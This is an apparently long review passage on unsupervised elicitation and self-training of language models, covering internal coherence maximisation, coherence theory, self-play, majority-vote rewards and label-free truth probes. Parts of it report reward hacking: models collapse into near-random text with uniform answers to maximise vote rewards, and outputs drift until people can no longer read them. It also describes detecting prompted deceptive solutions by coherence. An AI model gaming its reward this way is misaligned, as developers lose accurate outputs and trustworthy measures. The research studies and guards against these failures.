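The third method assigns labels instead of writing answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, start with unlabelled claims, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B", and search for a set of true/false labels that the pretrained model finds mutually predictable. They call this *internal coherence maximisation* (ICM). A labelled set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$ gets the score

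$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P\big(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled claims}\big) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how well the model can infer each label from the rest. $I(D)$ counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. It starts at 50 and is lowered to 20 or 30 if the search rejects too many labels.

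The search begins with a handful of random labels, typically eight. At each step it does the following:

1. It picks a claim, which may already have a label, and gives it the label the model finds most probable given the others.
2. It repairs any contradictions this creates, choosing the consistent combination with the highest score.
3. It keeps the change if $U$ has risen. If $U$ has fallen by $d$, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the "temperature" $T$ drops as the search goes on.

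With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 2% chance at the thousandth. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. On the three main benchmarks, the search averaged between two and four steps per claim. When documents are too long to fit together in one prompt, the researchers split the data into parts, train a model on all parts but one, and use it to relabel the part left out.

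Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. The two claims in each pair cannot both be true. A labelling that prefers honesty and correct code meets this constraint and follows a single pattern, but so does the opposite labelling, which prefers lying and hacking. Only the pretrained model's understanding of "harmless" favours the first labelling.

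Coherence conditions each answer on the *earlier* ones, while ICM conditions each label on *all* the others, so ICM's objective does not penalise a pattern for being improbable as a whole. Suppose two absurd answers occur together with probability 0.001 and never apart. Their coherence is about −10 bits, because the first one is so improbable. Their mutual predictability is zero, the best possible score, because each makes the other certain. The lack of this penalty helps to explain why ICM needs the contradiction count. Without that count, the search on one dataset of preference comparisons almost always ended by giving every claim the same label.

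Qiu and colleagues therefore describe ICM as a close relative of coherence optimisation. The two objectives nearly agree when there are so many answers that a few more hardly change any prediction. Conditioning each answer on all the others, as ICM does, also takes more compute, so they think ICM suits tasks with a few possible labels, while Gibbs sampling can handle free-form answers.

Neither method can find a standard that the model has no reason to consider. When Wen and colleagues defined good poems as those that mention the sun, but didn't tell the model, ICM did no better than chance. On benchmarks that test more familiar ideas, such as truthfulness, ICM did almost as well as training on the correct labels.

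### What the theorems guarantee

Suppose that $N$ randomly chosen questions come with correct labels, and a learner picks the answer sheet with the best balance between accuracy on those labels and a short description. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, Qiu and colleagues prove, the accuracy of that sheet over all the questions is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{2G + 2\log_2(1/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad G = -2\chi(\pi^*) + \log_2 e,$$

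where $\pi^*$ is the entirely correct sheet. $G$, which they call the optimality gap, is small when the truth has a short description under the chosen prior. If the truth takes 1,000 bits to describe and $\delta$ is 5%, then 100,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of about 80%. With 4,000 labels the formula goes below zero and guarantees nothing.

The paper's main theorem shows that, among all penalties based on description length, the highest lower bound on expected accuracy comes from using the prior closest, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the closest prior available, and under that prior the penalty is negative coherence.

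The theorem concerns a worst-case floor as the amount of data grows, so a method with a lower floor could still do better on ordinary tasks. Testing this would require comparing coherence with other penalties, such as those on the model's uncertainty or its distance from a reference model, on the same task with the same computing budget. Qiu and colleagues have not run this comparison, and they state that they have not established the optimality claim empirically.

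There is a second gap. The theorem is about a learner with labels, and the methods it is supposed to explain have none. Qiu and colleagues bridge this with an identity. Let $B$ be the pretraining data and $A$ the new answers. Then

$$P(A \mid B)\,P(B) = P(B \mid A)\,P(A).$$

Since $B$ is fixed, the answers that are most probable given the pretraining data are also those that best combine two properties: they fit together without any prior knowledge, and a model trained only on them would predict the pretraining data well. In that sense, the pretraining data replaces labels as the basis for choosing answers.

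Qiu and colleagues conjecture that maximising coherence alone gives the same result as the labelled procedure, but the identity does not prove this. They expect the two to match when the number of unlabelled questions is roughly comparable to the effective number of similar examples in pretraining. Their supporting argument is heuristic and assumes that log-probability rises linearly with accuracy and that averages per question stabilise as questions are added. They also suggest finding the right number of questions by trial and error, but this requires measuring accuracy, which takes some external feedback.

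### What the experiments found

The main test used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on sets of 100 questions from GSM8K. Each round kept some answers in the prompt as examples and sampled the rest again. The model's parameters never changed. In the best configuration, which kept a quarter of the answers each round, mean accuracy over 100 runs rose from 24.9% to 35.6% after 40 rounds. Keeping 85% of the answers gave only 27.7%.

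The paper also reports a peak of 45.9%, the average of each run's best round. Picking the best round requires the answer key. Someone without it would not know to stop near round 20, where the peak fell on average, so 35.6% is the fairer figure for a method without feedback.

A rerun with what the paper describes as the same setup gave a larger gain, from 23.3% to 44.9%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. In the rerun, accuracy also rose on 200 questions kept out of the loop, from about 30% to between 38% and 40%, so the gain is probably not limited to the questions in the loop. Meta reports 44.4% for this model on GSM8K with different prompting. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the procedure mostly recovers an ability that a better prompt would also bring out.

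The experiments also used a diluted form of the algorithm. When every answer came from the current context, some runs collapsed onto answers that were coherent but poor. Drawing each new answer from either the current context or the initial one, with equal probability, fixed this.

A second experiment used coherence to detect deception. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to groups of about five related problems in applied mathematics, and also, on instruction, solutions that were wrong but convincing. Qwen3-0.6B, a model far too small to follow the mathematics, then scored them. Judged by the sum of their separate log-probabilities, the deceptive solutions looked better. The researchers then subtracted this sum from the coherence of the group, which leaves only how much the solutions support each other. On that measure the honest ones came out ahead. (In the sauce table, the same subtraction gives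 1.74 bits for the mayo pair and 0.51 for mustard and ketchup.)

Qiu and colleagues explain that a false argument has to avoid true statements that would expose it, which can make it plausible by itself but fit poorly with related work. They also claim that being plausible across many related questions at once is equivalent to being truthful. The experiment can't support a claim that strong, because GPT-5 was prompted to lie and nobody tried to train a model to beat the score. The baseline, which they call "LLM-as-a-Judge", was also weak. It is a sum of log-probabilities, and a judge that reasons about a solution before grading it might do better.

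*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trains a model by rewarding answers that help to predict other answers, without knowing which are right. Training on this reward, computed by a model with only 0.135 billion parameters, restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost through malicious fine-tuning. In the paper's evaluation tests, resistance to deception grew as the gap in capability between the scorer and the models it scored widened. So a weak scorer can sometimes work because it compares answers and does not have to understand them.

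The third experiment of Qiu and colleagues compared priors. They used pretrained, chat and reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models to measure the coherence of eight other models' answers to open-ended research questions. Then they checked how well the coherence scores matched the eight models' places on LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. As the prior model got larger, the match improved most for purely pretrained models, less for reasoning models and least for chat models. This fits the theorem if training on human preferences pulls a model away from the process that generates true answers. But the experiment scored only eight models, and LMArena measures users' preferences, which are a rough stand-in for truth.

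### Where the theory predicts failure

The optimality gap changes smoothly with the prior, so a slightly wrong prior reduces accuracy only a little, but the harm to alignment is not limited in this way. If developers build a preference for readable text into the prior and get it slightly wrong, many rounds of optimisation can exploit the flaw until people can no longer read the answers, even though the answers remain correct. Qiu and colleagues sometimes saw a mild form of this, where the text grew unnatural after many rounds but still did well on automated benchmarks, so a developer who tracked only benchmark scores would have missed the problem.

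The same risk applies to other traits. Qiu and colleagues propose using an aligned model as the prior, arguing that deception would be hard to predict from such a model and would therefore score badly. But according to their analysis, a small error in that model could grow without limit.

Another test by Qiu and colleagues shows how a trait can spread. They ran 2,048 rounds of Gibbs sampling with Claude 3.5 Haiku on 12 scientific questions and four emotional ones, such as a user who has just lost a job. The scientific answers drifted towards the style of the emotional ones, which hardly changed, even though most of the questions were scientific. By the end, the model was describing photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". Qiu and colleagues describe this setup as lightly cherry-picked, and two others gave less consistent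 results in the same direction. The test measured style and did not check whether the answers were right.

Accuracy can fail when there are too many unlabelled questions in a niche. Suppose a model has read a few pages about an obscure legal code and then works through 10,000 unlabelled questions about it. The new answers can agree with each other so well that they outweigh the little the model learned from real text. In the extreme case, the new questions have nothing to do with the pretraining data, the optimality gap goes to infinity, and the guarantee no longer holds. Qiu and colleagues hold that this failure does not harm alignment, because the process itself embodies alignment. That can be true only if the prior's dispositions are the right ones for the niche.

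They suggest stopping earlier, using fewer questions, or optimising less strongly for coherence. To choose the right setting, developers have to measure the property they want to protect. Measuring readability requires people to read the output, and measuring accuracy in a niche requires experts who know the answers.

### Coherent and false

Conspiracy theories are often consistent, and a procedure that rewards consistency might settle on one. Qiu and colleagues answer that the search starts from a pretrained model. That model was trained on a vast amount of mostly factual text, so a belief system that contradicts this text begins with a low score. They add that stronger reasoning models will detect contradictions that weaker ones miss. They also argue from history that people have usually exposed false ideologies, such as the moral defence of slavery, by finding them inconsistent with new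 observations or ideas.

They do state that the correct answer sheet must have a shorter description than the average sheet drawn from the prior. Otherwise, the guarantee is empty and the procedure may converge on answers that are coherent but false.

The true sheet can meet the condition and still not be selected. Suppose the prior gives one false sheet a probability of 0.20, the true sheet 0.15, and 65 muddled sheets 0.01 each. The average description is about 5.2 bits long and the true sheet takes only 2.7, so it easily meets the condition. But the false sheet takes 2.3 bits, so maximising coherence selects it instead. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether the available signals are enough to single out one best set of beliefs.

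In an independent study, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) found that pretraining did not lead small models to prefer the truth over a consistent falsehood. He trained them from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and every error his generator could produce. A model that only copies frequencies scores 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59%, and smaller ones showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter.

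Larger models, with up to about 3 billion parameters, had the same problem. When the choice of error followed a pattern they could learn, the share of correct answers dropped from 55% to 43%.

Krestnikov expected compression to explain when models favour the truth, an idea close to coherence, but he withdrew the claim when his tests did not support it. In one test, the false rule stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 arbitrary constants, which made its description progressively longer. If models disfavoured long descriptions, the correct share should have risen with the number of constants. In the 86-million-parameter model, it was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% respectively. The 55.6% result is also an exception to his main finding, because a single consistent false rule lost to the truth. He offers no explanation beyond the fact that this rule corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem.

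These are small models, and truth and falsehood appeared equally often in their training data. On the open web, well-established facts appear more often than most errors and connect to many other facts. Qiu and colleagues' reply depends on this advantage, which protects least against misconceptions that are widespread, systematic and consistent with much of what people write.

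## Experiments on how much models gain

Zuo and colleagues' majority-vote loop tripled a small model's score on AIME 2024, but the same model might have scored as well with a better prompt, correct answers to train on, or more attempts per problem. Capability uplift is what a method adds beyond such alternatives, so the most useful experiments compare the method with at least one of them.

The usual measure for extra attempts is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If training raises pass@1 and leaves pass@64 unchanged, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. If pass@64 rises too, the model may have learned something new.

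### Matching correct labels

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM) comes closest to replacing human labels. It searches for a set of labels in which a pretrained model can predict each label from the others. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on ICM's labels and compared them with the same models fine-tuned on labels from other sources. The table gives their percentage accuracy on held-out examples.

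| Task | Correct or human labels | Labels from GPT-4o | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a GSM8K problem correct? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this TruthfulQA answer true? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |
| Which of two Alpaca responses is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

On the first three tasks, results with ICM are within about a point of results with correct labels. On Alpaca, a set of user requests with paired responses, ICM does better than labels based on one crowdworker's opinion per pair. People do badly on the blog task. Five annotators labelled 100 test pairs and were right 60% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for the model trained with ICM.

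These results look like a large uplift for a developer who has no labels, but no uplift for one who already has correct labels. Without labels, the pretrained models often did no better than guessing on the GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca tasks, even with a carefully tuned prompt. With correct labels, they did as well as with ICM or slightly better. ICM therefore removes the need for labelling, but ordinary training could already reach the same accuracy. All four tasks also involve judging a text, which is often easier than writing one.

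Wen and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the models simply tolerate noisy labels. They randomly corrupted correct labels to match the error rate of ICM's labels, and models trained on the corrupted labels did clearly worse than those trained on ICM's. They could not rule out that Llama's pretraining data included the benchmarks, since Meta has not released that data.

Their largest experiment avoids this problem, because its data was certainly not in the pretraining set. A pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which response in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest. The researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it to train an assistant over 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. They trained a second assistant using production-grade human labels. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus scored the two assistants equally on average,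 so the method worked on a commercial model but did not improve on human labels overall. The assistant trained with Claude's labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

### Tasks the model sets itself

Zhao and colleagues' Absolute Zero gives the model neither questions nor answers, but it keeps a code executor as an outside check. The same model proposes and solves the problems. As proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the executor runs the program to get the output. As solver, it is given part of this material and has to supply the rest. In *deduction* it predicts the output. In *abduction* it finds an input that produces a given output, and any input that works counts as correct. In *induction* it is given a description and half of a set of input–output pairs, and writes a program that must fit all the pairs. The executor runs each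 proposed program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ, since a program that behaves randomly has no single right answer.

A correct solution earns the solver 1, a wrong one −0.5, and a badly formatted one −1. A task that the solver always or never gets right earns the proposer nothing, and any other task earns it one minus the solver's success rate. For example, the proposer gets 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. This rewards the proposer most for tasks that the solver can solve but seldom does.

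A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best comparable model trained on human-written problems scored 48.6%. Larger versions gained more, with increases of 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 in another project that used human-written problems.

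Much of this gain comes from a low starting point. Zhao and colleagues began with pretrained models that had not been trained to follow instructions. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, Absolute Zero reached 46.8%, while the already released instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 46.7% on the same benchmarks. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) tested the released Absolute Zero models on other problems and found them well behind the instruction-tuned model. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the two 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models scored 32.8% and 40.1%, and the instruction-tuned model scored 49.7%. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose because the models differ in more than their self-play training.

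The self-set curriculum also accounts for less of the gain than might be expected. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and not the proposer, the average score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. When they instead removed two of the three task types, it fell to 43.3%.

R-Zero also invents its own problems, but it has no executor and trains on majority votes. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that three rounds raised Qwen3-8B-Base by 3.8 points on general reasoning. It reports gains for the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base of 7.5 points on general reasoning and 6.5 on mathematics. The larger model gained less, whereas in Absolute Zero larger models gained more. *Dr. Zero* (2026) uses self-play for question answering with a search engine, so its training signal is again partly external.

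### Rewards that rise and then collapse

For a while, a majority vote can be as good a reward as the correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each reward and tested it on competition problems outside the training data. The vote did about as well as the correct answers on two of three training sets, and at its peak it roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy on all three. On DAPO, a set of about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy with the vote peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at about three quarters of the accuracy that correct answers gave. It then fell sharply, while training on correct answers kept improving the model.

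After the collapse, the model wrote near-random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem. This earns the maximum reward because its attempts at each problem all agree. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from a small Qwen model trained on science questions. Asked how much sucrose a solution needed, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the top speed of a wheel, and both answers earned the maximum reward under the vote.

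Stopping in time would preserve the gain. The researchers suggest watching accuracy on a small set of labelled problems, though even a small set is external feedback.

He and colleagues looked for settings that would prevent the collapse. They varied four training settings across five internal rewards, and nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable configuration lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, while rewarding low uncertainty per word made the model repeat itself. Performance declined more slowly with majority voting.

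A small training set did prevent collapse. With 32 or 128 problems, the model stayed stable for 600 steps, but with 512 or more it always began to exploit the reward. He et al. suggest that a small set changes the model only locally, which would explain why methods that train on the test problems themselves, such as that of Zuo et al., look safer than training on larger sets.

A result from He and colleagues makes early gains harder to interpret. They chose 32 problems on which nearly all the model's majority votes were wrong and trained the model on those votes, yet its accuracy on two mathematics competitions rose. The improvement must therefore have come from something other than correct answers in the training data. One explanation they discuss is that models first learn to present their answers in the expected format. The effect of an internal reward also depends on the model family.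 In their tests, a pretrained Llama model failed by step 40 and a pretrained Qwen model by step 200, so a gain on Qwen is weak evidence about models in general.

Results in programming were similar. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems, using either real test cases or one of four measures of the model's confidence as the reward. With the best confidence reward, the model's score on LiveCodeBench peaked at 16.6% at step 30, slightly above the 15.4% it had reached with test cases by step 100. But with self-certainty, the confidence reward used in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, the score had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. By step 100, all four confidence rewards had cut the average response from about 7,300 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,000 or fewer,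 while training with test cases kept it near 5,300.

Jin and colleagues also tested whether the early gain was a useful head start. They switched models to real test cases partway through confidence training. These models did no better than models trained with test cases from the beginning.

The model they used, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, stayed stable in He and colleagues' experiments, which used mathematics problems and majority votes. He and colleagues conclude that a model's prior determines when it collapses, but the contrast suggests that the reward and the subject also have an effect. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also suggests that the reward has an effect. Majority voting declined sharply on three Qwen models, while a modified reward kept its votes more accurate on the same models.

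Self-verification is the main exception to the pattern of collapse. He et al. trained small Qwen models on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and let each model judge its own solutions. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgments and the reward became less accurate, but the model then recovered and its true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Checking a Countdown solution takes one line of arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to tasks where checking is hard.

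### Closed loops against correct answers

Qi and colleagues directly measured how much a model loses by judging itself. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. For example, if A says "B is a knave" and B says "we are both knights", A must be a knight and B a knave. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

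The model writes several solutions to each puzzle and judges each one several times. Solutions it consistently accepts become good examples, those it consistently rejects become bad ones, and the rest are discarded. Training then makes the good examples more probable relative to the bad. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure with the answer key in place of the model's judgement. The last column, calculated from their figures, is the gain from self-judgement divided by the gain from the answer key.

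| Gemma 3 model and training | Before | Own judgement | Correct answers | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, one round | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% | 13% |
| 4 billion, one round | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| 4 billion, easy puzzles and then harder ones | 31.0% | 44.8% | 53.3% | 62% |
| 12 billion, one round | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |

For the two larger models, self-judgement gives about 60% of the gain that correct answers give. The gap looks wider in the paper's summary, which compares 40.7% from one round of self-judgement with 53.3% from two rounds of correct answers. The figures in the table also slightly overstate the gain from self-judgement, because Qi and colleagues tried four thresholds for how consistent a judgement had to be and reported the best, a choice that requires an answer key.

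The model did better still when it criticised its wrong solutions, revised them, and trained on the difference between the rejected attempt and the accepted revision. This took the 12-billion-parameter model to 52.8%, close to the 53.6% it reached with correct answers, although the run with correct answers did not include revisions. The smallest model gained nothing from revision, partly because its criticism often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

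Each repetition of the loop improved accuracy less than the one before. The 4-billion-parameter model trained only on puzzles with two or three people. Its average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight people rose from 31.0% to 40.7% after the first round, 43.3% after the second and 44.1% after the third. The third round helped at only one of the four thresholds, and at the other three the model's final accuracy was below 43.3%. When the model instead trained on correct answers for one round after the first, its accuracy rose to 53.2%, about as high as after two rounds of training on correct answers. An outside check may therefore be most useful once further self-training brings little improvement.

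Gains were smaller when the training material was more varied. Qi and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model on 20,000 prompts that included proofs and science questions, for which no answer key was available. It improved by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on word problems with tables, but did not improve on GSM8K. The model's judgement was probably less reliable on open-ended answers, though the researchers could not separate this effect from that of the change in subject. On the puzzles, self-training raised pass@1 but hardly changed pass@32, as sharpening predicts.

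### Whether the gains compound

If self-improvement compounded, each round would make the next more productive, or the model would eventually solve problems that its original version could not solve in many attempts. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) tested for both signs in a loop with a perfect outside checker. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model is given two examples of a text transformation and has to write a program that also works on other examples. An interpreter runs each program, and the model trains on the ones that pass.

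In four independent training runs, the first round raised pass@8 by an average of 7.2 points on the easier tasks and 5.1 on the harder ones. The second round added 1.9 and 2.8 points, respectively. The table shows one run in more detail.

| | Original, 8 attempts | Trained, 8 attempts | Original, 64 attempts | Trained, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks | 46.0% | 53.0% | 68.0% | 61.5% |
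| Harder tasks | 38.0% | 46.0% | 57.5% | 52.5% |

In all four runs, the trained model did better than the original with eight attempts but worse with 64. Training made the model's usual solutions more common and some of its rare ones rarer, even though the checker never approved a wrong program.

Two rounds are too few to establish a general law. Strozzi also notes that gains from this loop had no way to compound, since it rewards only correct programs the model already writes and never pushes it to explore. The main counterexample he discusses is a project that ran reinforcement learning with outside rewards for thousands of steps on varied tasks. The trained model reportedly solved problems that the original model failed to solve even with the most attempts tested.

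The loss of rare solutions is related to, but milder than, the model collapse that Qiu and colleagues warn about. Suppose 1% of a model's answers take an unusual approach, and each new version learns to match the frequencies in 100 answers from the previous version. There is about a 37% chance that the first 100 answers don't include the unusual approach, and once it is missing, no later version can recover it. If developers keep the original data and add each new batch to it, the approach never disappears, and each batch has less influence as the dataset grows. In this simplified example, all later batches together add less than two thirds of the expected squared error that a single round adds when new data replaces old.

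Strozzi replaced the data each round to make any collapse easy to see. The number of different correct programs per solved task still rose from 2.8 to 4.1 during data collection. The narrowing appeared only when he gave the trained model many attempts at new tasks, so a developer who monitored only the diversity of the training data would have missed it.

#### Separating gains from noise

*Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows that such studies can easily mistake noise for learning. Xu, Yan and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B twice on 200 problems without training it in between, with one answer per problem and randomness turned off. The model appeared to learn six problems and forget nine, mostly because of the way the server grouped requests. A common test for new abilities counts problems that go from no successes to at least one. By that measure, the model also appeared to gain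 the ability to solve 7 of the 25 competition problems it had not solved before, again without training.

To avoid these errors, Xu and colleagues drew 128 answers per problem at each stage and compared every trained model with a baseline of 1,408 answers per problem from the untrained model. They tested three kinds of fine-tuning, which used the same stream of problems and similar amounts of text. One trained the model on its own answers that matched its majority vote, another on its own answers that matched the answer key, and the third on correct solutions written by a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. The test set was 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026. The last column covers the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts.

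| Source of training text | Accuracy before and after | Rarely solved problems improved |
|---|---|---|
| Own answers, majority vote (three runs) | 18.0% to 21.3%; 17.8% to 16.3%; 17.9% to 18.6% | 2, 1 and 0 |
| Own answers, answer key (one run) | 17.7% to 19.5% | 2 |
| Larger model's answers (three runs) | 18.0% to 31.0%; 17.7% to 32.4%; 17.7% to 33.5% | 10, 11 and 8 |

The answer key helped little more than the vote. The vote was already correct on about 77% of Xu and colleagues' training problems, so the two filters probably kept much of the same text. This overlap may explain the apparent conflict with Qi and colleagues' results. The larger model supplied solutions that Qwen rarely or never wrote, which no filter on Qwen's own answers could do. But on the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the larger model's advantage was too small to be statistically reliable.

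Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. Of 1,163 problems near the limit of its ability, the model lost 106 that it had usually solved before when it was trained with the answer key, and 88 when it was trained on votes. Measurement noise alone would account for about eight. Average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points in the run with the answer key, so the losses were not visible in the average.

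When Xu and colleagues used the vote as a reward in reinforcement learning on the same stream of training problems, the model collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs. In one run, the vote's accuracy rose from 78% to 85% shortly before the end, even as the model was breaking down and the share of answers cut off for length rose from 47% to 96%.

In this study, three short rounds of self-training that adjusted only a small set of added parameters gave the model little new ability. A longer training schedule might produce different results.

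### How much uplift remains

Qiu and colleagues claim that existing methods have already achieved most of the possible gain. This claim is best supported when a model is learning to judge familiar things. On three tasks, ICM performs only about one percentage point worse than correct labels, so a better method of the same kind could hardly gain more than that on those tasks.

Reasoning leaves more room for improvement. In Qi and colleagues' puzzles, self-judgement produced a gain about 40% smaller than correct answers did. Adding criticism and revision recovered much of the shortfall for the largest model they trained, using the same unlabelled puzzles. A clearer theory might make such improvements in procedure easier to find.

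In Strozzi's figures, the trained model solved 53% of the easier tasks with eight attempts, while the original model could solve 68% with 64 attempts. The 15-point gap is ability that the original model already had but self-training did not make readily available. A closed loop may recover only part of this gap, because it would have to recognise the rare correct programs without an interpreter.

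The claim that gains level off is weakest for training loops with an outside check. In Absolute Zero, which uses such a check, gains were still increasing with model size at 14 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Evidence that loops without an outside check level off therefore cannot show that automated training in general has reached its limit.

Most of these experiments also used open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles and short programs. Only the Claude 4 Sonnet experiment used a leading commercial model of its time, and it compared two sources of labels without measuring pass@k. Qiu and colleagues have not yet compared coherence with competing methods using equal compute, so the claim that little uplift remains is an extrapolation from small models and from methods that mostly predate the theory.

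## Experiments where the model learns the wrong concept

Researchers in the capability experiments could see a reward rising while accuracy fell because they had answer keys. The intended users of these methods would have no answer key. Wen and colleagues designed internal coherence maximisation (ICM) for tasks that people can't reliably demonstrate or evaluate. Suppose a laboratory uses ICM to train a model to flag subtly fraudulent accounts, but the labels separate well-written accounts from badly written ones. The labels would still be consistent with one another, training would run normally, and only someone who could recognise the fraud would notice the error.

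ICM did no better than chance on a poem task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems, and the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one poem mentioned the sun. They counted that poem as the better one. They asked Llama 3.1 70B only which poem was better, so no label-free method could have found the rule. But labels that ranked the poems by rhythm or imagery could be highly coherent and still score only about 50% against the hidden rule. Wen and colleagues conclude that ICM can bring out only concepts that are *salient* to the model, meaning prominent in how it already understands the task. They add that people would still have to check whether a model interprets a written principle as intended.

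### Features more salient than the truth

Pretrained models represent truth, but a method that looks for it without labels can find a more prominent feature instead. *Contrast-consistent search* (CCS), an early label-free method, searches a model's activations for a property that a statement and its negation can't both have. Truth is one such property, but *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proved that arbitrary other features also fit that description. In its experiments, such methods picked up whichever feature was most prominent.

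In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on three difficulties likely to arise in real data. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters, which judged each claim without writing out any reasoning. Several of the methods are *linear probes*, which compute a truth score as a weighted sum of the model's internal activations.

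| Method | Labels used in training | How it judges a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | None | Compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word |
| Bootstrapped prompt | None | The same, after examples that carry the model's own earlier labels |
| CCS probe | None | Finds weights that give a claim and its negation confident, opposite scores |
| PCA probe | None | Uses the direction in which claims and their negations differ most |
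| Easy-to-hard probe | Correct labels on a much easier task, comparing numbers | Applies the same weights to the hard task |
| Ceilings | Correct labels on the hard task itself | A prompt with correct examples, or a probe trained on them |

The researchers tested bootstrapping instead of ICM because *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi et al.) had found that bootstrapping often gives similar accuracy with far less compute. The set-up also favoured the label-free probes. Training such a probe doesn't determine which end of its scale means "true", so the researchers used labels to choose the end that scored better.

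In the first test, the model saw two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one. Canavan and colleagues added a distraction to one solution at random. Mentioning in the prompt that a professor had given the same answer as that solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra exclamation marks and question marks changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that the professor's opinion did the most damage because it is the most salient of the three distractions.

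In the other tests of salience, the competing feature was already in the data. LIAR is a collection of political statements from a fact-checking site, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method gave answers that matched political leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether comments from news sites were sexually explicit, every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. A clear instruction in the prompt was often not enough to select the right concept.

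### Rare cases and questions without answers

The second difficulty is imbalanced training data. Someone searching for malicious code will have mostly harmless examples, and without labels can't tell how many are malicious. When Canavan and colleagues trained on only wrong GSM8K solutions, CCS and PCA did at least about as well as on balanced data. Training on only correct solutions made both much worse. The result with only wrong solutions is unexpected because CCS should struggle with imbalanced data. It first subtracts the average activation of all claims marked "true", and does the same for those marked "false", so that the probe can't simply learn which word came last. If every claim in the training set is wrong, every "true" is a mistake, and the subtraction should also remove the signal of being mistaken.

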